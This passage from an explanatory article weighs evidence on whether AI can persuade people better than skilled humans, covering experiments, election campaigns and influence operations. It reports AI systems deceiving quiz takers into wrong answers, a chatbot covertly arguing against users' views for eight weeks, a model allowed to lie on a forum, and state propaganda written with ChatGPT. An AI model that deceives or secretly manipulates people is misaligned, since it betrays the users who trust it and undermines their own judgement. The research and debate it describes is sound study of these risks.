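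In much of the debate, one side denies that an AI could make people do whatever it tells them to, and the other asserts that an AI could persuade people better than the best human can. Caplan's point doesn't count against the second claim, because an AI could be more persuasive than any human without being able to control people. Participants sometimes sort persuasive power into levels, which helps to show who disagrees with whom.

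| Level | What the AI could do | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Convince people of things it explains well, but less reliably than a friend or a good salesman | – |
| Ordinary human | Match a good salesman or a determined relative | An AI has no money, status or company to offer in return |
| Charismatic leader | Win people over to a cause that reshapes their lives | Such leaders depended on circumstances and mass publicity |
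| Personalised mass leader | Do the same with huge numbers of people, each in the way that suits them | Campaigns and religions already adapt their messages to different groups |
| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things wholly out of character | Hypnosis seems to need a willing subject |
| Total control | Make anyone do anything | Nobody can predict or steer a brain that precisely through text |

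Sceptics usually have the last two levels in mind, and people who worry about AI persuasion usually mean the third and fourth.

Sceptics also argue that a text channel limits even a brilliant persuader. A chess program far stronger than any human would lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces, and an AI that can send only 500 words may be similarly handicapped. People often persuade each other by offering something besides words, such as a salary from an employer or a test drive from a car dealer.

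The usual reply to the claim that an AI would be limited to text is that a real AI could also speak, make videos, recruit human helpers, spend money its owner gave it, and earn trust by giving good advice for months. This is a fair reply, but it changes what people are arguing about. Someone who counts bribery and blackmail as persuasion will find superhuman persuasion easy to imagine. But an AI with a million pounds to spend on bribes is persuasive for the same reason as a human with a million pounds, so a comparison of skill has to give both the same budget.

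The case for total control rests partly on an analogy with image-recognition software. Changing a picture in ways a person would hardly notice can make the software mistake one object for another. If brains had similar weaknesses, the right sounds or words might trigger a particular action. But researchers find these changes by examining the software's inner workings or by testing it thousands of times. Nobody can inspect a living brain in that detail, and a person remembers earlier attempts and becomes suspicious.

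### The skill-ceiling argument

A more careful sceptical argument is that AI would have neither control over its audience nor an edge over the best human persuaders. It rests on the idea that activities differ in their skill ceiling, meaning how much better the best possible player could be than a competent one. The ceiling is low in noughts and crosses, where two careful players always draw, and very high in chess. Sceptics think that high ceilings are rare and mostly occur in activities with fixed rules, clear results and little luck, all of which persuasion lacks.

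They add that famous politicians seldom repeat their success in a different political environment, which suggests that their success depended on suiting the circumstances. Salespeople need some skill, but beyond a fairly low standard their success depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

Luck makes differences in persuasive skill harder to see. In the 2026 data, the results of single conversations had a standard deviation of roughly 20 points, and the AI led the coached debaters by about 4 points. If one person talks to the AI and another to a debater, the AI has about a 56% chance of producing the larger change (Φ(4 / (20 × √2))). On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, this would be a gap of only about 40 points, while the best chess programs are hundreds of points above the world champion.

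But luck averages out over many conversations, so if the AI and the debaters each had 1,000, the AI's average would almost certainly be higher. An activity can therefore involve a lot of luck and still have plenty of room for skill. A campaign that talks to thousands of voters will benefit from that skill, even though no single conversation proves much. The average is limited by how far the audience can be persuaded, which can't be inferred from the amount of luck.

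One reply to the point about circumstances is that a politician has one career and has to hope that the times suit it, whereas an AI could approach many people, or support many candidates, and continue with those who respond. If sales depend on finding the right customers and making many attempts, a system that can hold thousands of conversations at once has an obvious advantage. The sceptics could accept this advantage in quantity and still deny that the AI is better in each conversation.

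The sceptics' other main argument is that people resist persuasion. They grow wary of someone who pushes too hard, and a campaign's opponents respond with arguments of their own. The efforts of two equally skilled sides may largely cancel out, however skilled they are. This limits what persuasion achieves in a balanced contest, but not what a persuader can do against a weaker opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues worry about the unbalanced case, in which the side with the most capable AI beats a rival with a stronger argument or more talented human advocates.

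Some sceptics argue that because humans have always depended on persuading each other, natural selection may have brought this ability closer to its limit than mathematical ability, which our ancestors hardly needed. But the same pressure would also have made people better at resisting persuasion, and both abilities could improve for a very long time without either reaching a limit. Any such adaptation would have been to talking face to face in small groups, not to typing policy arguments to strangers.

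### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted a ceiling on how far AI can exceed the best humans at persuasion. They argue that people can and should keep AI under control as a tool, which would be easier if fears of superhuman persuasion turned out to be wrong.

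They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and especially if they also have "simple automated tools". They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

The human baseline is therefore trained people. The prediction is more likely to hold if they have teams and simple tools, but it already applies to trained individuals without them. Simple tools are also far less capable than a modern language model. Narayanan and Kapoor separately claim that AI is not more intelligent in any useful sense than people acting with its help. The two claims need different tests. An AI that beat unaided professionals at getting people to harm their own interests would refute the prediction about persuasion, even if professionals with an AI assistant did just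 as well.

Their reason is what they call irreducible error, the part of a result that nobody can predict because it depends on chance. Forecasters measure their accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where 1 means the event occurred and 0 means it didn't. Suppose that an event has a 70% chance, given everything anyone could know. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average score of

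0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

A forecaster who says 80% averages 0.22. Lower scores are better, so even a perfect AI could improve on this person by only 0.01.

The argument is weaker for persuasion, because a persuader tries to change an outcome rather than predict it. Chance limits how well anyone can predict whether a particular voter will switch sides, but how much a good argument can raise the probability of a switch depends on the voter. The claim that humans are already close to the limit of persuasion therefore needs separate evidence.

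Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their prediction is not fully precise, since it is unclear how much to allow for human weaknesses such as limited patience. They also think speed, the main human weakness in chess, rarely matters in other work. Persuasion by text seems to be an exception, because the AI in the 2026 experiments lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did.

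### Whether the limit is at the human level

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why humans should already be at the limit. The group, which expects AI to advance very fast, argues that the most skilled person in a village of 100 is usually worse than the most skilled in a city of a million, who is worse than the best in the world. Someone who knew only the village could not have predicted a Steve Jobs or a Ronald Reagan. On this view, treating today's best human as the limit is like seeing the fastest runner reach 25 miles per hour and concluding that nothing can go faster.

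This is a good argument against placing the limit exactly at the best human, but it doesn't show how far above that the limit is. If skill follows a bell curve, the best person in a village of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best in a city of a million about 4.9, and the best of eight billion about 6.4. Going from the city to the world multiplies the population by 8,000 but adds only 1.5 standard deviations. If the standard deviation among persuaders is 2 percentage points on the attitude scale, as one reading of the 2026 data suggests, that adds 3 points.

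AI Futures Project thinks talent has a longer tail than a bell curve, which would make the rarest people more exceptional than a bell curve predicts. Their other example, forecasting, also involves more than talent. Forecasting improved after researchers identified the best forecasters, put them in teams and found better ways to combine their forecasts. Someone setting an upper limit on forecasting in 1980 would have based it on professional pundits and set it too low. Better methods might improve persuasion too.

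### Whether later results refute the prediction

The blogger oliviahelens goes further in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, arguing that events are already proving the prediction wrong. The 2026 essay cites the GPT-4 debate experiment, several suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to an AI companion.

A result refutes the prediction only if the AI clearly outperforms trained humans and the persuadees act against their own interests. The debates meet neither condition, because GPT-4's opponents were untrained and the outcome was an opinion, not an action. The suicides and the assassination attempt involve terrible harm, but they include no comparison with a human persuader. It is also unclear how much the chatbot contributed, since the person may already have been in crisis. These cases bear on whether AI can be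 dangerous, not on whether it is more persuasive than trained people.

Other experiments come closer.

| Comparison | Were the humans trained? | Did persuadees act against their own interests? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 against debate opponents | No | No, they gave opinions |
| Claude against quiz persuaders | No, but they could win a bonus | Yes, in a small way, when they chose a wrong answer |
| AI against elite debaters | Yes | No, they gave opinions |
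| AI against canvassers raising donations | Yes | Doubtful, they gave away up to £1 |

The quiz is the most interesting case for the second condition, because Claude was better than the human persuaders at talking quiz takers into wrong answers, which lowered their chance of a bonus. But the quiz takers believed they were choosing the right answer, so they were deceived about what served their interests and did not knowingly act against them. Fraud works the same way, and the wording of the prediction doesn't exclude it. The comparison is limited, however, because the human persuaders had no training.

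The fundraising experiment used trained humans but only weakly tested whether people would act against their self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, for testing whether people would give up a £20 bonus to charity. They argued that people often donate voluntarily, so the test reveals little about whether an AI could get someone to do something dangerous. The same objection applies to a £1 donation. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call it low-stakes and want future research to test votes and large or recurring donations.

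Nobody has refuted the prediction yet, but the 2026 results weaken the reasoning behind it. If trained humans were close to the limit for changing political opinions by text, an AI could not have moved the same kind of audience four to six points further. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people defend their interests much more firmly than their opinions about the state pension, and that skilled fraudsters are already close to the limit for persuading people to act against their interests. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by comparing AI with professionals who test companies' defences against fraud, using real money that participants get back afterwards. However, the experiment would have to deceive people about something they care about, which an ethics committee might not allow.

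### Matching the approach to each listener

The main argument that AI could be far more persuasive than the best humans starts from the extraordinary effect that some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders have on certain people. None of them succeeds with everyone, but most people may be susceptible to somebody. An AI that could use whichever approach suited each listener would then surpass any single human, even if it never invented a new approach.

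The logic is sound, and is the same as for the best-suited variant of the best-person standard. How much matching adds depends on how differently people respond. Suppose every approach has the same average effect over the whole audience, but its effect on individual listeners follows a bell curve around that average. The table shows how much an AI would gain by always picking the most effective approach for each listener.

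| Approaches to choose from | Gain if effects vary by 5 pp | Gain if effects vary by 1 pp |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 pp | 1.5 pp |
| 100 | 12.5 pp | 2.5 pp |
| 1,000 | 16.2 pp | 3.2 pp |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Optimists about matching expect large differences between people. Sceptics suspect that about a hundred types of listener would cover nearly everyone, and in the table, going from 100 to 1,000 approaches does add less than going from 10 to 100.

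The full gains also depend on the AI predicting perfectly what will work. If its predictions correlate at only 0.3 with the real effects, it gets 30% of the gain, so 12.5 points becomes less than 4. People who expect AI to be highly persuasive think personal data will make the predictions accurate, because many people have left years of writing online. An AI might even test arguments on a simulation of the listener before using one.

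There is little evidence so far that personalization produces such gains. Neither the Zurich field experiment nor the corrected GPT-4 debate results show a clear benefit from personal information. Both used only basic facts such as age and political views, though, and richer data might help more. Coppock's finding that different groups respond to political messages in much the same way suggests that the gains could stay small.

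An AI may not need to know the listener if it can make enough arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims may have worked because it raised the chance that people met the arguments they were most receptive to. If so, the AI was already matching arguments to listeners by trying many of them. The researchers' data can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as people taking a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

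The examples of extraordinary humans are also weaker evidence than they seem. Cult leaders attract people who are looking for something, not a random sample of the public. Part of their influence comes from the group around them, and a friend's influence comes from the friendship. An AI can copy a cult leader's words, but it can't fully use the approach without the community that made those words effective.

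A related argument is that people's preferences are inconsistent, and that a persuader who sees the inconsistencies can exploit them. In the textbook case, someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a preferred drink. After three swaps, this person has the original drink and is three pennies poorer, and the persuader has not had to lie. Real people can notice the cycle and stop, though, so the example shows that a weakness exists but not how much anyone could gain from it.

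It is also uncertain whether developers could train an AI to reach whatever limit persuasion has. A chess program learns from millions of games with clear results, but measuring persuasion takes time and real people, which some sceptics think will slow progress. Others reply that a company with millions of customers could train its AI on what they buy. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow the release of most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations labelled with how much they persuaded people could help to train persuasive models.

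### Whether a slight edge is enough

Some people who worry about AI persuasion think it hardly matters how far AI can exceed the best humans. An AI only slightly better than the best human could hold private conversations with millions of people at once, which no human leader can do, and steer all of them towards the same goal.

In this argument, the AI's advantage comes mostly from the number of people it reaches, as some invented figures show. A gifted human who talks to 20 people a day and persuades 10% of them wins over 2. An AI that talks to 100,000 people a day and persuades 11% wins over 11,000, but an AI only half as persuasive as the human would still win over 5,000. The argument is therefore a good reason to worry about cheap persuasion on a large scale, but not a reason to treat the point at which AI overtakes the best human as especially important.

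A persuasive edge over the best humans matters more when an AI can't make up for a low success rate by trying thousands of other people, such as when it needs the agreement of the head of a particular company or government. It also matters when rivals can reach the same audience just as cheaply, because the contest may then depend on who is more persuasive.

Reaching millions of people is harder than generating millions of messages. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms can require account holders to prove their identity, and that few people would spend 14 minutes in a political chat without being paid. They add that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each viewer. If so, an AI's owner might gain more by reaching more people than by making the AI more persuasive.

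### The search for the most persuasive facts

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, approaches the question through computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires. In his model, a persuader has a list of facts and chooses which to reveal. The listener then updates a belief in some claim *E* by the rules of probability. The problem is whether there is any selection of facts *R* for which

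P(*E* given *R*) ≥ *p*

where *p* is the level of belief the persuader wants to reach. In a trial, *E* could be that the defendant is guilty and *p* could be 95%.

The persuader can't reveal every fact that looks helpful, because one fact can change what another suggests. Suppose a witness saw Anna's car outside a burgled house. This points to Anna until the jury learns she lives next door. If the jury then hears that she told the police she was abroad that night, the car is incriminating again. With 30 facts there are about a billion selections. A computer that checked a million per second would need 18 minutes to try them all, but with 60 facts it would need more than 36,000 years.

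Wojtowicz concludes that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed selection is quick to check, but finding one that works is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known method solves every such problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. He suggests that this helps explain why people can be persuaded even when all the facts are public, since they can recognise a convincing case they could not have assembled themselves. It may also explain why law and politics employ so many highly skilled people.

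The published proof contains an error. It relies on the exact cover problem, in which no two of the chosen sets may overlap, but the construction only ensures that no element belongs to all of them. The conclusion is still true, because the proof can use set cover, another NP-complete problem, instead. In this version, each fact rules out some rival explanations but also makes the persuader's own claim a little less likely. With suitable probabilities, the persuader has to rule out every rival with as few facts as possible, which is the set cover problem.

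The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't mean that persuasion is usually hard. Wojtowicz gives the example of someone who wants to make an average look high and can choose which measurements to report. They only need to report the highest ones. Many real arguments may be nearly as simple, in which case a competent human will find the best selection and an AI can't improve on it.

In hard cases, trying every possible selection of facts is a poor way to reach superhuman persuasion, even with enormous computing power. Each additional fact doubles the number of selections, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more facts in the same time.

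However, a persuader only needs a better selection of facts than a rival has found, not the best possible one. Good shortcuts often find strong solutions to NP-complete problems without trying every option, and a system that can recall and compare many more facts than a person may use them well. The theorem is consistent with an AI beating humans in this way, but it doesn't show by how much. The best selection might raise the listener's belief from 60% to 61% or to 95%, depending on the facts.

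The model also assumes that the persuader knows how the listener will react to each combination of facts. This is often the hardest thing to find out in a real conversation, and more computing power helps only if the AI has something to learn it from. If no selection of true facts from the list supports the claim strongly enough, an honest persuader cannot reach *p* with any amount of computing, though a dishonest one can add false facts to the list.

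## Evidence from persuasion outside experiments

In November 2026, Tadepalli asked why nobody can find the effects of superhuman persuasion outside experiments. Every election campaign and intelligence agency can use AI models like the ones that beat the debaters and canvassers, so if those models are so persuasive, some of their users should already be shifting votes or public opinion on a large scale. Tadepalli looked for such effects in elections and on social media, found none, and concluded that success in experiments doesn't carry over to the real world. The argument covers only direct persuasion, in which an AI gives people information and opinions, and not, for example, an AI that controls what a platform recommends.

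### The 2026 midterm elections

The AI-generated ads in the American midterm elections of November 2026 are a poor test of the experimental results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on them. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost badly, and Tadepalli reports that campaigns admitted the ads weren't very effective. But the AI's lead over skilled humans comes from live conversations, and the ads weren't interactive. People may also have chosen the message and used AI only for the pictures.

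Text conversations with voters are a better example. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that have tried using AI chatbots for these conversations, including that of Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia. The chatbots work from material the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, but only some try to change voters' minds. In one campaign that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that is 1,700 who replied and 170 to 340 who stayed that long.

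These figures show that the chatbot reached few people, but they don't measure how well it persuaded the ones it reached. They also lack a human baseline. Most voters presumably ignore texts from human volunteers too, and without the volunteers' reply rate we can't tell whether the AI did better or worse.

Tadepalli finds the election results most compelling. If AI messages had changed many minds, the party that used them most should have done better than its polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. But this comparison could not detect an effect of realistic size. With a reply rate of 1.7%, a chatbot that persuaded a fifth of those who replied would gain about three votes for every 1,000 voters it texted. Polls can easily be off by more than that for other reasons, such as one party's supporters being less willing to answer.

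Human campaigners also have little visible effect on elections. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that campaign contact shortly before a general election changes one vote in 800. An AI three times as effective would change fewer than four in 1,000. The lack of a visible swing therefore doesn't show that AI isn't superhuman, since professional canvassers don't cause one either, and they moved opinions by about 7 points in the 2026 experiments.

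The lack of observed effects is better evidence against strong claims about AI persuasion than against modest ones. An AI that could convince most people of anything in a single conversation would have won over most of the voters who replied to it. Campaigns would have seen this in their own records, even if polls didn't show it, and their rivals would have rushed to copy them.

### Influence operations

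Tadepalli's other main evidence comes from covert propaganda. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. In its first report, it graded five of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. None scored above 2. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

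The Breakout Scale measures reach, so a low score doesn't show that the messages failed to persuade the people who read them. The first report also dates from 2024, before most of the models in the later experiments existed, and OpenAI can describe only the operations it has caught. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats it as an open question whether those campaigns change public opinion.

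An investigation found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China, and Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind. That may be right, but people tend to notice clumsy AI accounts and overlook good ones. In the Zurich experiment, AI comments earned deltas for about four months while the forum's users thought the accounts belonged to ordinary members.

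### Slow adoption and safeguards

One possible reply to Tadepalli is that campaigns have hardly begun to use AI for persuasion. In Marketplace's *How U.S. political campaigns have used generative AI* (2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a research and advocacy group, said in January that campaigns had so far used it to work faster, not to persuade voters. By September, 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, according to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article. That is few, given that all 435 House seats were up for election, but campaigns may also get AI through consultants or from other companies.

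Campaigns were still trying out AI conversations a week before the vote, so slow adoption is a good explanation for why those conversations had no visible effects. It doesn't explain why $187 million of AI-generated ads had so little effect, and it will become a weaker explanation with each election.

AI companies' safeguards are a poor explanation for the lack of successful propaganda, because a foreign government can avoid them by running an open model on its own computers. Safeguards may matter more for campaigns. The 39 candidates paid for their subscriptions despite the limits that leading companies place on campaigning, so the rules didn't keep campaigns away, but they may still have stopped a chatbot from doing something more effective, such as inventing facts.

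### Who is willing to talk with an AI

On 20 August 2026, *Science* published *Powers of Persuasion*, a news feature on AI persuasion. According to 虎嗅网's summary, the feature reports that Yale researchers used Facebook ads to offer people a dollar to talk politics with an AI. About 8,000 people saw the ad, but only 73 had a conversation of at least two rounds.

The figure comes from the *Framework* paper by Chen and colleagues, who wanted to know what it would cost a campaign to get voters into a conversation. They first ran an ad on Meta's platforms that offered no payment. It cost about $200 and produced 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. Then they ran the ad that offered a dollar. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. Paying people lowered the cost per conversation from $3.68 to $2.64 because each one required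 less advertising.

The 8,253 people saw the ad while looking at something else, and many may not have read it. The team also didn't run a matching ad for a conversation with a person, so the low response may reflect a dislike of political conversations, or of ads, more than a dislike of AI. The result therefore doesn't show that more than 99% of people refuse to discuss politics with an AI.

The figure is more useful as an estimate of how many people a campaign could reach this way. If 130 million American adults saw the ad and responded at the same rate, about 1.1 million would write at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that this would produce 57,000 votes, or one for every 2,300 people who saw the ad. Even that may be optimistic, because it assumes that the chatbot works as well on these people as on paid survey participants, who engaged more readily, and because people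 tend to respond better to a university's ads than to other advertisers'.

Many people talk to chatbots without an ad or payment to prompt them, and the leading chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025. A chatbot could therefore try to persuade people during conversations they start themselves. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

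| Type of persuasion | Shift in attitude | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 pp |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 pp |

One open conversation changed attitudes about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The experiment is stronger evidence than anything from the midterms, since random assignment rules out other causes. But the hidden persuasion may have had a small effect only because the policy rarely came up. The experiment also had no human persuader, so it can't show whether a friend who brought up the same policy now and then for eight weeks would have changed attitudes more.

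Hidden persuasion may work better when people have no firm opinion. According to 虎嗅网, the *Science* feature describes a test in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books, and 68% of people chose that book.

### What a paid conversation supplies and removes

Simon accepts that AI can persuade people but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon therefore expects such bottlenecks to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, whether people use it for good or ill.

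Attention is a particular problem for AI because its most persuasive format, conversation, requires so much of it. Simon cites an experiment with more than 42,000 people in Britain in which conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages. People can read a short message while scrolling, but a conversation takes several minutes and some typing. If 100 people read the message for each person who agrees to a conversation, the messages produce more than 60 times as much total change as the conversations.

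Experiments pay participants for their attention, which may help the AI more than its human rivals. A paid participant will read a 294-word reply, but someone waiting for a bus may not. Canvassers have learned to keep strangers from closing the door, a skill that is useless when the stranger is paid to stay. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" for this reason, and also suspects that people who volunteer for them don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

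The same experiments remove much of what human persuaders normally rely on, such as trust and status. A party member, for example, may support a policy because the party's leader does. Persuaders outside experiments can also try more than once, which matters if the effect of one conversation mostly fades within months. A salesperson who hears "not now" in March can call again in June. AI can have repeated contact too, and Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. But eight weeks of stealth persuasion had only a small effect, which suggests that repeated contact alone isn't enough.

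Most experiments also fix the proposal in advance, so persuaders can't offer anyone a better deal. Binder argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026) that most persuasion works by showing people that something is in their interest, and that the easiest way to do this is to find something that really is. For example, a chatbot might find that a household would save £200 a year with another energy supplier, which would also pay the chatbot's owner a commission. Binder expects sufficiently intelligent AI to be superhumanly good at finding such deals. If so, experiments with fixed proposals could underestimate AI persuaders as well as human ones.

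### Per conversation, per person approached and per pound

Experiments compare persuaders by their effect per conversation. Campaigns and companies also care about how many people they have to approach and how much they have to spend, and persuaders can rank differently on each of these measures.

Suppose a politician, a salesperson and a chatbot try to get residents of a town to join a home insulation scheme. People know the politician and usually stop to talk, but the politician's time is expensive. The salesperson costs less but has to approach more people for each conversation. The chatbot sends texts at 5p each, and 99% of recipients ignore them. Both figures are invented.

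| | Politician | Salesperson | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People approached | 200 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Conversations | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Sign-ups | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Total cost | £600 | £300 | £500 |
| **Sign-ups per 100 conversations** | 10 | 15 | **20** |
| **Sign-ups per 100 people approached** | **6** | 3 | 0.2 |
| **Sign-ups per £100** | 2 | **5** | 4 |

The chatbot is best per conversation, the politician per person approached and the salesperson per pound. The link between the three measures is

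sign-ups per pound = (share who talk × share of those who sign up) / cost per person approached

For the chatbot, this is (0.01 × 0.2) / £0.05, or 4 sign-ups per £100. If 2% of people replied instead of 1%, and the same share of them signed up, the chatbot would get 8 sign-ups per £100, more than the salesperson. It would still get far fewer sign-ups per person approached than either human.

Outside an experiment, even the figures per conversation can be misleading. The few people who answer a text about insulation are probably more interested in it than the average person who stops to greet a politician. If 15 of the chatbot's 20 sign-ups would have joined anyway, it persuaded only 5 people. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people who have already agreed to talk, but that means they can't measure how good a persuader is at starting a conversation.

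### Forethought's judgement

In October 2026, Linch estimated for Forethought that AI is between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in the broadest sense. The experiments support the upper end of that range, but Linch gives them less weight than a general impression of AI's effects in the world, because they test narrow tasks in contrived settings. The reach and impact of AI persuasion seem to Linch much smaller than one would expect from a system at or above the professional level. Linch allows for some notable exceptions and describes the uncertainty as moderate.

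Linch also sees reason to rate AI higher, because experiments may not bring out everything a model can do. GPT-4o was at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test and at the 98th in the Zurich experiment, where it was free to lie, but this comparison is weak because the two rankings measure different things. The freedom to lie is a better argument, since anyone who uses AI to manipulate people will probably let it lie, while researchers usually can't.

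Relying on real-world impressions makes sense for such a broad definition, since no experiment has tested AI at most of the activities it includes. But impressions of impact reflect opportunity as well as ability. A gifted diplomat can't negotiate a treaty unless a government employs them, and few organisations have yet given an AI the job of a diplomat or a sales director. Impressions are also hard for others to check.

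A field trial could replace part of that impression with data. A campaign could randomly assign voters to human staff, an AI with the same budget, or an uncontacted control group. It would need to survey voters from all three groups, including those who never replied to the campaign's messages, because comparing only the people who replied would bring back the selection problem. The reported midterm results didn't come from such a trial.
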